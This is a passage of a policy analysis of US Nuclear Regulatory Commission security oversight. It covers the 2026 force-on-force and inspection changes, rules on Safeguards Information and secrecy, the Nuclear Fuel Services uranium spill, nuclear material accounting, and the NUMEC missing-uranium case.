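NRC staff recommended something close to the NEI's second option. On February 3, 2026, they sent the commissioners NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program Including the Force-on-Force* (2026; SECY-26-0015) as part of the agency's response to Executive Order 14300. On January 1 of that year, the NRC had cut its own exercises from two to one per inspection under a plan the commissioners approved in 2024. It also inspected one exercise that the licensee ran itself. The staff wanted to return to two NRC exercises, hold both in one visit and stop observing the licensee's.

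The commissioners replied in NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum dated April 2. They accepted most of the paper but not the second exercise, and they added a step the staff had not recommended.

| | Staff proposal, February 2026 | Commissioners' decision for 2026–2028 | Commissioners' plan after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises at each plant every three years | Two, both run by the NRC | One run by the NRC, and one run by the licensee that the NRC inspects | One, run by the licensee while the NRC observes |
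| Who writes the scenario | The licensee, if it wishes, from conditions the NRC sets | Same as the staff proposal for the NRC's exercise | Details due in June 2028 |
| Formal result | None | None | None planned |

Under the new arrangement, the NRC chooses the target sets, the routes of attack and which capabilities from the threat standard to use. The licensee can then turn these into a full scenario, which the NRC must approve. Staff expected most licensees to do so.

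#### Fewer inspection hours

The paper covered all routine security inspections of power plants, not only the exercises. It replaced eight of the 11 inspection procedures with two new ones and scheduled cybersecurity inspections every three years instead of every two. Staff estimated that inspection time at each plant would fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. After the commissioners' decision, *Security Baseline Inspection Program Changes* (Bream, 2026) put the new total at 138 to 161 hours. More than half of the reduction came from the force-on-force exercises, mainly because inspectors would spend less time planning them.

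The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) presents this as achieving the same goals with "about half the resources". That slightly overstates the cut, because it compares the old programme's normal hours with the new one's minimum hours. Measured against the old minimum of about 216 hours a year, the cut is between a quarter and a third. Part of it came before the commissioners voted, because in June 2025 the NRC told its inspectors to examine only the minimum number of items at each plant unless they found poor performance.

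The case for fewer inspections is weakest in cybersecurity. In 2025, 41 of the 61 problems NRC security inspectors recorded at power plants concerned cybersecurity. The NRC expects that number to fall as licensees gain experience, and its staff thought compliance had improved enough to justify less frequent visits. They also warned that longer gaps between visits could delay the discovery of problems that licensees missed.

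#### Exercises without a pass or fail

Staff argued that the labels "effective" and "ineffective" had created a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over planning scenarios. A pause in the action or an unrealistic simulation could also decide the result. They thought plants would concentrate on finding and correcting weaknesses without the labels. An ineffective exercise no longer counts as a deficiency by itself, though inspectors can still record other failings and check that the licensee corrects them.

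This argument has some merit, because a manager who fears a public failure has a reason to argue for an easier scenario, and the old system gave managers two weeks to do so. But the penalty was already the mildest the NRC had, so removing it would probably not change behaviour much.

The labels also gave the public an annual count of failures, one of the few measures of guard performance it could follow, since the NRC keeps the details of each exercise secret. Staff acknowledged that the report to Congress would need a new format because the agency would no longer decide formal outcomes. Without those outcomes, nobody outside the agency will be able to tell whether plants start to fail more often when licensees write the scenarios.

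#### A limit on difficulty

The staff also told the commissioners about two changes that did not need their approval. One is a scoring system that limits how many of the capabilities in the threat standard an exercise can combine. The industry is developing it from a system DOE uses, and the NRC will evaluate it before adopting it, tentatively in January 2027. The other change is to stop acting out certain tactics that are hard to simulate fairly and assess them in other inspections instead.

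The staff wanted scenarios to be "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". The commissioners had already applied that criterion when they wrote the design basis threat, so applying it again to each exercise would make the exercises easier than the standard they are meant to check. Staff conceded that the limit could create a perception that exercises did not test the full threat. This would be true of any single exercise, although a series of different exercises could still cover the whole standard.

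### What one exercise can miss

Suppose a plant's defence is weak enough to fail 30 percent of exercises. The chance that it passes two independent exercises is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so two exercises will expose the weakness 51 percent of the time. Three exercises, the number per inspection in the programme's early years, will expose it 66 percent of the time. If the NRC runs one exercise every three years, such a plant will take ten years on average to fail one. With two exercises every three years, it will take about six.

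Two exercises in the same week are not fully independent because they involve the same site and many of the same guards. A problem such as poor training may well affect both results, in which case the second exercise adds less information. It adds more if the two attacks test different parts of the defence, which was the staff's main argument for holding two. They pointed out that a single exercise could end quickly, involve few of the guards or test only one line of attack.

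The difficulty of the scenario can matter more than the number of exercises. If a hypothetical plant had a 30 percent chance of failing a hard exercise and a 10 percent chance of failing an easier one, two easy exercises would expose its weakness only 19 percent of the time. One hard exercise would be a better test, so it matters who writes the scenario.

The commissioners' arrangement for 2026 to 2028 gives the NRC two chances to see a plant defend itself, in one exercise run by the NRC and one run by the licensee. If a weakness had a 30 percent chance of causing the plant to fail the first exercise and a 10 percent chance in the second, the NRC would find it 37 percent of the time. After 2028, when only the licensee's exercise remains, that would fall to 10 percent. If licensees made their exercises as hard as the NRC's, the chances would be 51 percent through 2028 and 30 percent afterward.

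### Should plants test themselves?

Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's reactor office, defended the new approach in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said licensees know their own sites better than the NRC does, so involving them will make the scenarios more realistic. He added that the NRC would still pick the target.

Licensees know their sites best, so they also know which attacks their guards handle well. As long as the NRC chooses the target and approves the scenario, it can stop a licensee from avoiding the site's weak points. This seems a workable compromise until 2028, if the NRC's reviewers have enough time. Staff allowed two people two days to approve a licensee's scenarios, compared with four people and three days when the NRC writes them itself.

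Staff compared the new system with the NRC's tests of emergency planning, where licensees write their own exercises, and with the examinations for reactor operators. The emergency exercises are not a close match, because a mock attack needs attackers who want to win. In a practice emergency nobody is trying to beat the plant's staff, so the result depends less on who plays the other side.

The plan for after 2028 is much harder to defend. The commissioners told staff to prepare for "moving away from" the laser equipment and mock attackers that the NRC now provides. The NEI proposed something close to this before September 11, and Orrik opposed it. The NRC's reasons are cost and the industry's better record, but the industry built that record while the NRC ran the tests. Drills between exercises would also matter more if the licensee ran the only exercise, yet the security rule the NRC proposed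 in June 2026 would reduce them.

### Does the decision break the law?

In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and argued that their conflicts of interest "violate the commission's congressional mandate". He has since called the industry's request "legally dubious".

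Section 170D requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include exercises, but does not plainly require it to run the exercises itself. If its inspectors watched a licensee's exercise and then judged the plant's defence, that could count as an evaluation. The law also lets the commissioners decide which measures against conflicts of interest are necessary.

But the NRC's staff listed three such measures: mock attackers independent of the site, standard laser equipment, and scenarios the NRC writes with little help from the licensee. They said the NRC uses none of these when it observes a licensee's own exercise. If observation becomes the whole programme, the agency will have to replace all three or do without them. If it does without them, the commissioners would have to explain why measures the agency had used for two decades were no longer necessary.

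Lyman's claim is therefore premature as a description of the April decision, since the NRC will still run an exercise at each plant in the current cycle. But it is a serious objection to the plan for 2028. The NRC's lawyers had no objection to the staff's proposal, but that proposal did not include the later switch to licensee-run exercises. NRC officials seem to know that the question is open, as Bream promised in a presentation that the staff's June 2028 paper would set out the controls needed to keep satisfying Section 170D. The scoring system could also conflict with the requirement to simulate the threat as fully as practicable if it made exercises much easier than the standard.

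The NRC (2026) issued its new procedure for force-on-force inspections on June 5, and the changes took effect on July 1. The commissioners asked for the 2028 paper for their information, not for a vote, so the staff can make the switch after notifying them unless they intervene.

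## Keeping security information secret

The NRC keeps the details of its mock attacks secret because an account of how a plant's guards lost would help a real attacker. Alarm layouts, patrol routes and the list of weapons in the design basis threat are just as sensitive. But guards, contractors and local police need much of this information, and few of them hold a government security clearance. The NRC therefore has three sets of rules for protecting it.

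| Type of information | Who may see it | Who decides | What disclosure can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | People with a clearance who need it for their work | Government officials | Prison, up to life for revealing nuclear weapons data in order to harm the United States |
| Safeguards Information | People who need it for their work and pass an FBI check and a background check | Authorised people at the licensee or the NRC | Civil fines, and prosecution for wilful violations |
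| Lesser labels, such as "Official Use Only" | People the NRC chooses to share it with | Trained NRC staff | No single penalty in law, though employees can face discipline |

### Classified information

Classified information comes in two categories. Restricted Data, defined in the Atomic Energy Act, covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production and use of special nuclear material. National Security Information is other material, such as intelligence about terrorist groups, that officials classify under an executive order.

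A person needs a clearance to see classified material, and a company that holds it needs a separate clearance for its site. Part 95 of the NRC's regulations sets out how licensees must protect this material. These rules matter most at fuel plants, especially those that work for the Navy.

### Why the guards needed a middle category

Classifying every security plan would have been impractical. Thousands of guards would have needed clearances to read their patrol orders. Contractors who install alarms and police who plan to help respond to an attack would have needed them too. Leaving the plans as ordinary government records would have been worse, because anyone can request such records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

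Congress created a middle category, Safeguards Information, in June 1980 by adding Section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section's current text, *42 USC 2167*, requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorised disclosure of a licensee's detailed security measures and its procedures for controlling and accounting for nuclear material. FOIA lets agencies withhold information that another law protects, so the NRC can refuse requests for Safeguards Information.

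Congress also limited this power. The NRC must act through orders or through regulations open to public comment. The U.S. Code requires it to justify them as imposing "only the minimum restrictions needed". The NRC cannot use the section to keep information from the responsible committees of Congress.

The NRC's main rule on keeping security information secret is *Protection of Safeguards Information*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). It covers security and guard-training plans, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, the size and weapons of response forces, and the secret details of the design basis threat. It also covers the parts of inspection reports that reveal uncorrected weaknesses.

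A licensee can give a new guard or an alarm contractor access to this information without waiting for a security clearance. The person must need the information for their work (a "need to know"), pass an FBI criminal-history check, and be found trustworthy and reliable in a background check. Police officers are exempt from these checks because of their jobs, and the NRC presumes that police agencies' own procedures protect the information well enough.

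The handling rules are strict but practical. Staff must lock up documents when no authorised person is with them, except in an alarm station that authorised people occupy continuously. They can send documents by first-class mail in two sealed envelopes, with nothing on the outer one to show what is inside.

Labelling a document as Safeguards Information is easier than removing the label. An authorised person at a company can decide that a document contains Safeguards Information, and must put their name on its first page. Removing the label requires the NRC's involvement or consultation with whoever applied it. This protects against careless release, but it also means that documents can stay secret because nobody has a reason to ask for the label to be removed.

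The background checks used to cover fewer people. The NRC (2006) explained in a proposed rule that it had limited authority to require fingerprints until Congress expanded that authority in 2005. In September 2007 the NRC ordered fingerprinting for more people with access to Safeguards Information, and in October 2008 it revised its general rule. The revision also created a version of Safeguards Information with lighter handling requirements, mainly for research reactors with smaller or less dangerous amounts of nuclear material.

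In practice, the line between Safeguards Information and classified information has been blurry. The NRC (2005) described Safeguards Information as unclassified but protected "more like" classified material. An archived list of the NRC's security orders refers to "classified safeguards information", although Safeguards Information is by definition unclassified.

### Labels that need no special law

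The NRC also withholds information that fits neither of these categories. It calls this "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information" and has used labels such as "Official Use Only". Staff trained in the agency's policy decide what to label. If someone requests a document under FOIA, the NRC can refuse only if one of that law's exemptions applies. The requester can appeal within the agency and then sue.

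The federal government is replacing labels like these with a single system, Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI). The NRC published its policy on the new system in November 2021 and a directive the next month, but said its old programmes would continue until it switched. According to the NRC's *CUI Frequently Asked Questions*, the new system will also include Safeguards Information.

The change has been slow. The old label still appeared in the title of a June 2026 notice about changes to reactor licences, according to *NRC Documents for Comment* (2026), a list kept by the watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert.

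Congress defined Safeguards Information and required the NRC to justify restricting it. The NRC's lesser labels for sensitive information had no comparable limits, and in 2004 the agency used them in two decisions to withhold far more than necessary.

### Withholding plants' security findings

Before August 2004, anyone could check online how a nuclear power plant was performing on security. The NRC rated plants under its Reactor Oversight Process, which covers reactor safety, radiation safety and security, and updated the results every quarter. After September 11 it reviewed its website and then put the security results back, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2008).

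On August 4, 2004, the NRC announced that it would stop publishing some security information. It explained in a report to Congress that it would withhold site-specific information about security inspections, assessments and enforcement that might help a terrorist plan an attack. Democracy Now!'s *Nuclear Power Plant Safety Lapses No Longer Public* (2004) made the change sound broader than it was, since the policy covered security, not safety in general. It quoted Representative Ed Markey of Massachusetts, who warned that the decision would "further deepen public skepticism" about the NRC's performance.

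In the announcement, NRC chairman Nils Diaz said the commissioners had deliberated "for many months" over the balance between openness and security (NRC, 2004). The agency would still give relevant information to state officials, local police and other federal agencies, so people who might have to respond to an attack would keep their access.

Public Citizen, which later sued over the design basis threat, asked the NRC what had prompted the decision. The NRC replied in November that it had recognised, "in hindsight", that much of the security information it used to publish could help attackers. The reply did not explain why the agency had changed its mind almost three years after September 11, even though it had already reviewed the same information once.

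The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the most likely reason was that the NRC was about to resume full mock attacks, which it did that November. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't establish whether the NRC wanted to protect plants or avoid embarrassment. Publishing a failed exercise could have both helped attackers and embarrassed the plant.

The NRC had good reason to hide weaknesses that plants had not yet fixed. But it left the older results online, reasoning that their age and the plants' corrections made them less useful to attackers. By the same reasoning, it could have published each new finding after a delay. Its rules on Safeguards Information already allowed it to release general investigation reports once a licensee had corrected the problem.

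Instead, the NRC became more cautious that autumn. On October 25 it temporarily closed its online library for another security review, according to the NRC (2004). On November 9 the commissioners confirmed that the public would not see specific security findings.

#### A partial reversal

In April 2006 the commissioners agreed to publish the cover letters of security inspection reports. The NRC (2006) said each letter would show whether inspectors had found problems and whether the plant had corrected them or taken other steps to compensate, but would not describe the problems. The letters became public on the NRC's website that May.

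The policy is still roughly the same. NRC's *Inspection Reports for Operating Power Reactors*, a web page the agency last reviewed in June 2025, provides the cover letters and cites the November 2004 decision as the reason for withholding the details.

The NRC's unclassified annual report to Congress gives only totals for the whole industry. For 2006, it listed 298 security inspections of power reactors and 73 findings, of which the NRC rated 67 as having very low security significance and six as having low to moderate significance. Someone living near a plant could learn from these documents that inspectors had found a problem there, but not what it was.

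### The uranium spill at Nuclear Fuel Services

The other 2004 decision began with a request from DOE's Office of Naval Reactors, which oversees the reactors in Navy ships. In March that year, the office told the NRC that some documents on the NRC's website could, when combined, weaken security at Nuclear Fuel Services, a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes Navy fuel. The concern was legitimate, because individually harmless documents can reveal a lot together.

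The NRC's response was far too broad. That August it told staff to mark all future correspondence about Navy work at the Erwin plant as "Official Use Only". It gave the same instruction for BWX Technologies in Virginia, the only other company it licensed to hold highly enriched uranium. It also removed 1,740 documents from its public records system. According to *Tenn. Nuke Accident Hidden From Public*, an August 2007 Associated Press report published by CBS News, the NRC in practice withheld every document about the two companies, including papers about the policy itself.

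On March 6, 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked from a pipe at the Erwin plant into a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material, and then onto the floor. A supervisor noticed yellow liquid running under a door into a hallway. Enough had leaked to start a nuclear chain reaction, either in the glovebox or in an old elevator shaft where the liquid could have collected. The NRC later wrote that a chain reaction would probably have exposed at least one worker to enough radiation to cause "acute health effects or death".

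The spill hurt nobody, according to World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year*. But it kept the plant closed for seven months, according to a New York Times account summarised in Physics Today's *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (2007).

The public learned of the spill more than a year later, when the NRC described it in an annual report to Congress as one of the three most serious events of the year. The commissioners had to hold a special vote before the report could name the plant. Documents the NRC released in July 2007 showed the spill was one of nine violations or test failures at the company since 2005.

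The secrecy also kept the public from using its legal right to request a hearing. In February 2007 the NRC issued an order changing the plant's licence to require safety improvements. Anyone affected had 20 days to request a hearing, but staff had marked the order, including the notice of that right, "Official Use Only", so the public did not know the order existed.

Members of Congress from both parties objected. In a July 2007 letter to the NRC's chairman, Republican representatives Joe Barton and Ed Whitfield agreed that the agency should withhold sensitive security information, but complained that it had also hidden many documents "of no security significance". Democrats John Dingell and Bart Stupak made the same point in their own letter.

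NRC officials had already begun to agree. At a closed meeting that May, Commissioner Edward McGaffigan said that protecting security information was "entirely separate" from dealing with an event that could have killed a worker. Luis Reyes, the agency's senior staff official, said the pendulum had perhaps "swung too far".

In June the commissioners told staff to reconsider the criteria for withholding information about the two plants. In July the NRC (2007) released the order, an edited transcript of the closed meeting and a review of the plant's performance. It also gave the public a new 20-day period to request a hearing.

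An NRC spokesman said it could be hard to separate the plant's secret work for the Navy from its commercial work. But the spill happened on the commercial side, and the agency separated the two well enough to publish the order once it tried. The agency also said the order did not identify any current security issues. It could therefore have published the order in February.

The case shows a risk of making one agency responsible for both safety and security. A policy meant to protect Navy fuel from attackers also concealed a serious safety failure unrelated to any attack. The secrecy may also have reduced the pressure on the company to improve. The NRC rated the spill as its second most serious type of violation, but it required a review of the company's safety culture by outside experts instead of a fine. Even the company's executive vice president, Timothy Lindstrom, said it would have been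 better to discuss the spill publicly 18 months earlier.

### Secrets in licensing hearings

People who challenge a licence in a hearing may need to see Safeguards Information to make their case. They have to pass the same FBI and background checks as anyone else and show that they need to know what is in the document.

When someone challenging a licence application asks for a document containing secret security information, whoever created the document, often the applicant, first decides whether the challenger needs it. If the NRC's staff also have the document, they decide instead. The presiding officer of the hearing settles any dispute.

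Companies have to submit their security plans to the NRC, so its staff will usually decide whether challengers can see them. That is better than leaving the decision to the applicant, but the staff normally take part in the hearing too, often supporting a licence they have already reviewed. The presiding officer is therefore an important safeguard for challengers.

Even with a fair presiding officer, challengers have to explain why they need a document they have not read. If they get it, they can discuss what they learn only with others who have access. A local group could therefore prove that a plant's plan was weak but be unable to tell its own members why.

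The NRC has a separate procedure for less sensitive information. The June 2026 notice on Three Mile Island Alert's list came with an order explaining how to request access, so challengers at least knew that the information existed.

### Reassuring the public without showing the evidence

Secrecy also makes it harder for the NRC to show that it has done its job well. In its 2006 audit, GAO wrote that withholding the design basis threat, security plans and test results had "made it difficult for the agency to alleviate concerns" about security at power plants. People wanted to know whether the revised design basis threat matched the danger after September 11, and whether plants had done enough to meet that standard.

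GAO found that plants had made substantial improvements, some beyond the requirements. The NRC knew this too, but could not show the public its evidence. This probably made accusations of industry influence harder to rebut, even where they were wrong.

Auditors with access to the secret details can partly solve this problem. In the public version of its audit, GAO could call one site's defences questionable without naming the site or explaining how to exploit the weakness. But such audits are occasional and do not replace the regular, plant-by-plant results that the NRC stopped publishing in 2004.

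### The changes proposed in 2026

The security rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 would make secret information easier for licensees to use but would not make more of it public. The NRC acknowledged that it had expected people to treat Safeguards Information "more like classified information" and argued that this was too restrictive for unclassified material.

#### Networked computers

Licensees currently have to store and process Safeguards Information on computers that are not connected to any network unauthorised people can use. The proposal would let staff view it on networked computers. The files would stay on a protected system, and a user's computer would only display them. The system would need the security controls for Controlled Unclassified Information specified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards.

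The NRC's best argument is that designers of new reactors cannot easily plan for security if they have to move to an isolated computer whenever they need a sensitive document. The agency also argued that cybersecurity had matured since it last changed these rules.

Its other argument, that the current restrictions did not fit the design basis threat, is weaker. That threat focuses on attackers who do not work for a government, which limits what the NRC requires private guards to fight. But foreign governments may still try to steal security plans, and may pass them on. Licensees can also protect their computers against spies even if their guards could not fight soldiers.

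Displaying files without storing them on a user's computer reduces the harm from a lost laptop, but it does not fully protect against malicious software that records the screen. This risk may be worth taking for a design team, since the plant does not exist yet and the team can still change its defences. The risk is harder to justify for the complete defence plan of a running plant, but the NRC's proposal would allow files to be displayed this way in both cases.

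#### Phone calls

Licensees could encrypt phone calls with commercial encryption that meets a federal standard, FIPS 140, without asking the NRC to approve the system. Draft guidance includes simple precautions, such as turning off automatic transcription and making sure everyone in the room is authorised.

The proposal seems sensible, except that it would accept products that are only "compliant with" the standard as well as those "validated against" it. Validation means that an accredited laboratory has tested the product, while a manufacturer can claim compliance without that test. If the NRC stops approving systems itself, requiring validation would be a cheap replacement for its approval.

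#### Classified material

The proposed changes to Part 95 are the least controversial. Companies cleared by the NRC currently have to follow both Part 95 and the general rules for companies that handle classified government information, and the two sometimes conflict. The NRC would delete eight sections of Part 95 that duplicate the general rules, rewrite others to refer to those rules, and keep only the requirements specific to companies it clears.

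Companies would no longer have to resubmit their security procedures every five years or keep monthly logs of security incidents. They would have to report any actual or suspected loss of classified information within an hour of discovering it, and follow up in writing within 48 hours. If an investigation then found that no loss had occurred, they would have to report that too.

#### Clearances and commercial secrets

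In August 2026, the NRC issued a separate rule making two related changes, effective October 26 unless significant objections arrived by September 10 (NRC, 2026). One change replaces the agency's own detailed criteria for granting clearances with a reference to a standard that applies across the executive branch. The NRC was already using that standard, so its clearance decisions should not change.

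The other change would make it easier to keep commercial information secret, because companies that ask the NRC to withhold it would no longer have to explain what harm its release would cause. The NRC pointed out that the Supreme Court had rejected a similar test in 2019, so the law did not require the explanation. But the requirement gave the public some idea of why a document was withheld, and made companies think about whether they needed the secrecy.

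## Counting material that could be used in a weapon

Guards and secrecy mainly protect nuclear material from outsiders, but an employee might carry it out in small amounts over months without setting off an alarm. Licensees therefore have to measure their special nuclear material, record its movements and check their stock, so they notice if any goes missing. The NRC calls this material control and accounting, and its strictest requirements apply to the sites whose material would be most useful for a bomb.

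### Three categories of material

The NRC sorts special nuclear material by type, by quantity and, for uranium, by enrichment, which is the percentage of the uranium that is the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent, and most power reactors use fuel with up to 5 percent. The NRC counts uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. In the table, each category covers amounts up to the threshold for the next one.

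| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | More than 1 kg | More than 15 g |
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | More than 500 g | More than 15 g |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent | Never | 10 kg or more | More than 1 kg |
| Uranium-235 in uranium enriched to less than 10 percent | Never | Never | 10 kg or more |

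A site that holds both plutonium and highly enriched uranium must multiply the mass of its plutonium by 2.5 and add the mass of its uranium-235. A total of 5 kg or more puts it in Category I. A site with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium has 3 + (2.5 × 1) = 5.5 kg, so it is in Category I, although neither amount would be enough alone. The thresholds of 5 kg and 2 kg date back at least to 1976, when the NRC and ERDA used them to choose the 15 sites for their joint review.

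Only Category I sites have to defend against the theft version of the design basis threat. Sites in the other two categories hold either less material than the amount the NRC considers most dangerous, or uranium that would need more enrichment to be of much use in a bomb. They are supposed to notice a theft early and help the authorities recover the material, but they don't have to defeat a team of armed thieves.

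This is a reasonable way to decide where to spend money on guards, though the lines are somewhat arbitrary. A site with 4.9 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium falls in Category II, but two such sites together hold well over the Category I amount.

### What the arithmetic shows

A power plant can count its fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor. A fuel plant has a harder job because it turns uranium into liquids, powders, pellets and scrap, some of which sticks inside pipes and filters. Its staff have to estimate the stock from weights, samples and radiation readings, and then compare the result with their records:

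inventory difference = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose, in an invented example, that a plant begins a six-month period with 500.0 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It receives 120.0 kg and ships 90.0 kg, so it should have 530.0 kg left, but its staff measure 529.4 kg:

500.0 + 120.0 − 90.0 − 529.4 = 0.6 kg

The importance of that 0.6 kg depends on how accurately the plant measures. The standard error of the inventory difference is the typical size of the gap that measurement error alone would produce. If the errors in the four figures are independent, staff can square them, add them and take the square root. Errors of 0.17 kg in each stock figure and 0.05 kg each in receipts and shipments give:

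√(0.17² + 0.17² + 0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.25 kg

Part 74 of the NRC's regulations requires Category I licensees to take inventory at least every six months. They must investigate and report a difference that exceeds both three standard errors and a fixed amount (300 g for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 200 g for plutonium). The difference at the plant in the example exceeds the fixed amount, so the reporting requirement depends on the standard error. If the standard error is 0.25 kg, three standard errors is 0.75 kg and the plant does not have to report the difference. If it is 0.15 kg, the limit falls to 0.45 kg and the plant must report it.

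A plant that measures badly is therefore less likely to have to explain a gap. To counter this, the NRC makes Category I licensees report a standard error of 0.1 percent or more of their active inventory, which is roughly the material they held or moved during the period. Between stocktakes, these licensees must test each stage of production. The tests must have at least a 95 percent chance of detecting the sudden loss of a Category I amount, within three working days for the material easiest to use in a bomb and within seven days for the rest. The requirements for Categories II and III are looser.

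A limit of three standard errors produces few false alarms. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, a plant that has lost nothing will exceed the limit about once in 370 stocktakes. But the limit also misses some real losses. If the plant in the example had lost 0.6 kg, it would exceed its limit only 27 percent of the time with a standard error of 0.25 kg, and 84 percent of the time with a standard error of 0.15 kg.

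Adding up the differences over several years helps reveal small, repeated losses. A loss of 0.3 kg in every period would rarely push the measured difference past a limit of 0.75 kg, but after ten periods the total loss would be 3 kg. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that total is only 0.25 × √10, or about 0.8 kg, so the loss would stand out.

An inventory difference of zero does not prove that no material is missing, because a measurement error can hide a loss. Victor Gilinsky, one of the NRC's commissioners, warned his colleagues about this in June 1977, when the agency was preparing to publish its licensees' inventory differences for the first time. A large difference does not prove theft either, because it could also come from a bad measurement, a clerical mistake or uranium stuck in a pipe.

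### What auditors found in the 1970s

In May 1977, GAO's Elmer Staats reported to Congress in *Commercial Nuclear Fuel Facilities Need Better Security* that measurements at fuel plants were accurate to within 0.1 percent at best and 80 percent at worst. Major commercial plants had failed to account for thousands of kilograms of special nuclear material since 1955. Staats did not conclude that anyone had stolen it, but he thought gaps of this size greatly weakened the system.

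Accounting was also slow. Enough material for a weapon often went unaccounted for over periods of one to two months. At one plant GAO visited, a significant amount of plutonium was missing for about six weeks, and neither the company nor the NRC could be certain whether the cause was a clerical error, a poor measurement or theft. The NRC eventually decided that the plutonium was in pipes and machinery where nobody had measured it.

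GAO also criticised the NRC for applying its limits to whole plants. If one workshop is 0.8 kg short and another has 0.7 kg too much, the plant is only 0.1 kg short and nobody investigates the first workshop. Staats recommended monitoring each area separately. Category I licensees now test each stage of production, which addresses much of this problem.

Because the measurements were so uncertain, Staats argued, plants would have to rely more on guards, searches and locks. The joint task force of 1976 had found these weak too. Three of the 15 sites it reviewed could not be relied on to stop a single dishonest employee, and the most common faults included poor control of access to the material and poor searches of people leaving. At one plant GAO visited, the company had unknowingly hired a guard whose criminal record, under another name, included a 20-year sentence for bank robbery. Police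 arrested him over another bank robbery while he was working there.

### The uranium missing from Apollo

The most serious suspicion of theft concerned a reactor fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC) ran the plant, and the materials it used there included highly enriched uranium leased from the government. In 1965 the AEC took inventory at the plant and found a large shortage.

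Roger Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair* brings together the declassified record for the National Security Archive, a research organisation. Mattson led an NRC task force that touched on the case in 1977 and later wrote a book arguing that the uranium went to Israel, so he is not neutral. But the main figures come from the government's own audits. In 1966 the AEC calculated that 178 kg of uranium-235 had gone missing since the plant opened. It could attribute about 84 kg to known processing losses, which left 93.8 kg unexplained. NUMEC paid for the missing uranium but maintained that other processing losses could explain the rest.

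GAO investigated the case in 1967 and estimated total losses through the end of 1966 at about 260 kg. This was only about 1.2 percent of the uranium-235 the plant had received, but 52 times the present Category I threshold. GAO could not tell when or how the losses occurred because the company's records were too poor.

The AEC's accounting relied on companies to keep honest records and to pay for whatever material they lost. In February 1966, AEC staff told the commissioners that this system might therefore miss deliberate diversion, for example if a company and a foreign buyer agreed to ship more than the paperwork showed. The staff advised the commissioners to take the position that they had no evidence or suspicion of diversion but could not say for certain that none had happened.

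The first half of that position was weak because hardly anyone had looked for evidence. Mattson found no sign that the AEC or the FBI searched for evidence of theft when the shortage came to light. The FBI interviewed NUMEC's president, Zalman Shapiro, in June 1966 about his company's business with Israel but not about the missing uranium.

In April 1968 the CIA's director asked the attorney general to have Shapiro investigated. The FBI tapped his telephone and documented his contacts with Israeli officials, some of them intelligence officers, but ended its active investigation in 1969 without establishing that material had been diverted. Shapiro denied any diversion, and the Justice Department never charged him.

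### The CIA briefs the NRC

The NRC inherited this history in 1975. That autumn one of its engineers, James Conran, began telling senior officials that he needed to know what had happened at Apollo to judge whether the agency's safeguards were good enough. ERDA had refused to give him the information. An ERDA official offered to provide it if Kenneth Chapman, the head of the NRC's safeguards office, insisted, but Chapman declined to do so.

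In February 1976 the CIA briefed the NRC's commissioners and a few senior staff. The best account comes from McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues (1978), in *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations*, an internal NRC investigation that the government kept secret until 2014. The investigators interviewed 32 people but could not fully reconstruct the briefing, and they knew of no written record or recording. The CIA had put a packet of papers on the table and then taken it away. Nobody at the NRC had asked to keep it, and the NRC lacked adequate storage for such sensitive material.

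Those present disagreed about the strength of the CIA's evidence. The NRC's chairman, William Anders, wondered whether the CIA's briefer was on a personal crusade. Carl Builder, who ran the safeguards division, heard theories, circumstantial evidence and much "color", and did not think this was enough to change a rule. Commissioner Richard Kennedy thought the CIA had offered a series of hypotheses with nothing to link them. But Peter Strauss, the NRC's general counsel, thought that if the CIA's information was accurate, the circumstantial case was strong, because uranium was missing and someone had a motive and an opportunity to take it. He said he would not personally claim there was "no evidence".

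ERDA briefed the commissioners the same month. Anders recalled ERDA's briefer saying that the FBI and the AEC disagreed with the CIA's briefer, but Chapman remembered that ERDA's briefer did not address diversion at all. The NRC had no good way to judge who was right, because its own staff had not investigated the case and the CIA and ERDA controlled the files. When Chapman sent an official to the CIA to read more, the official saw between two and four freshly typed pages. A year later, an ERDA official told members of Mattson's task force that they could not see a joint file on Apollo because they did not need to know what was in it.

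The NRC took the intelligence to someone who could investigate, which was the most useful thing it could do. Anders alerted the White House, and the attorney general opened a criminal investigation in 1976. The briefing had much less effect inside the agency. Chapman and Builder reasoned that very senior American officials must have approved any diversion, so it had no bearing on how to design safeguards. This was a poor reason to drop the subject, because a company's managers might have removed the material whether or not anyone in Washington had approved it, and the NRC was responsible for making that hard to do.

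Documents released since then strengthen the case for diversion but don't settle it. Former AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg wrote in his diary in 1978 that the CIA had found highly enriched uranium traceable to the United States near Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona. Mattson found signs that the CIA had not shared everything it knew with the NRC. In April 1977 the CIA's general counsel wrote that the claim that there was no evidence was "difficult to square with our intelligence information".

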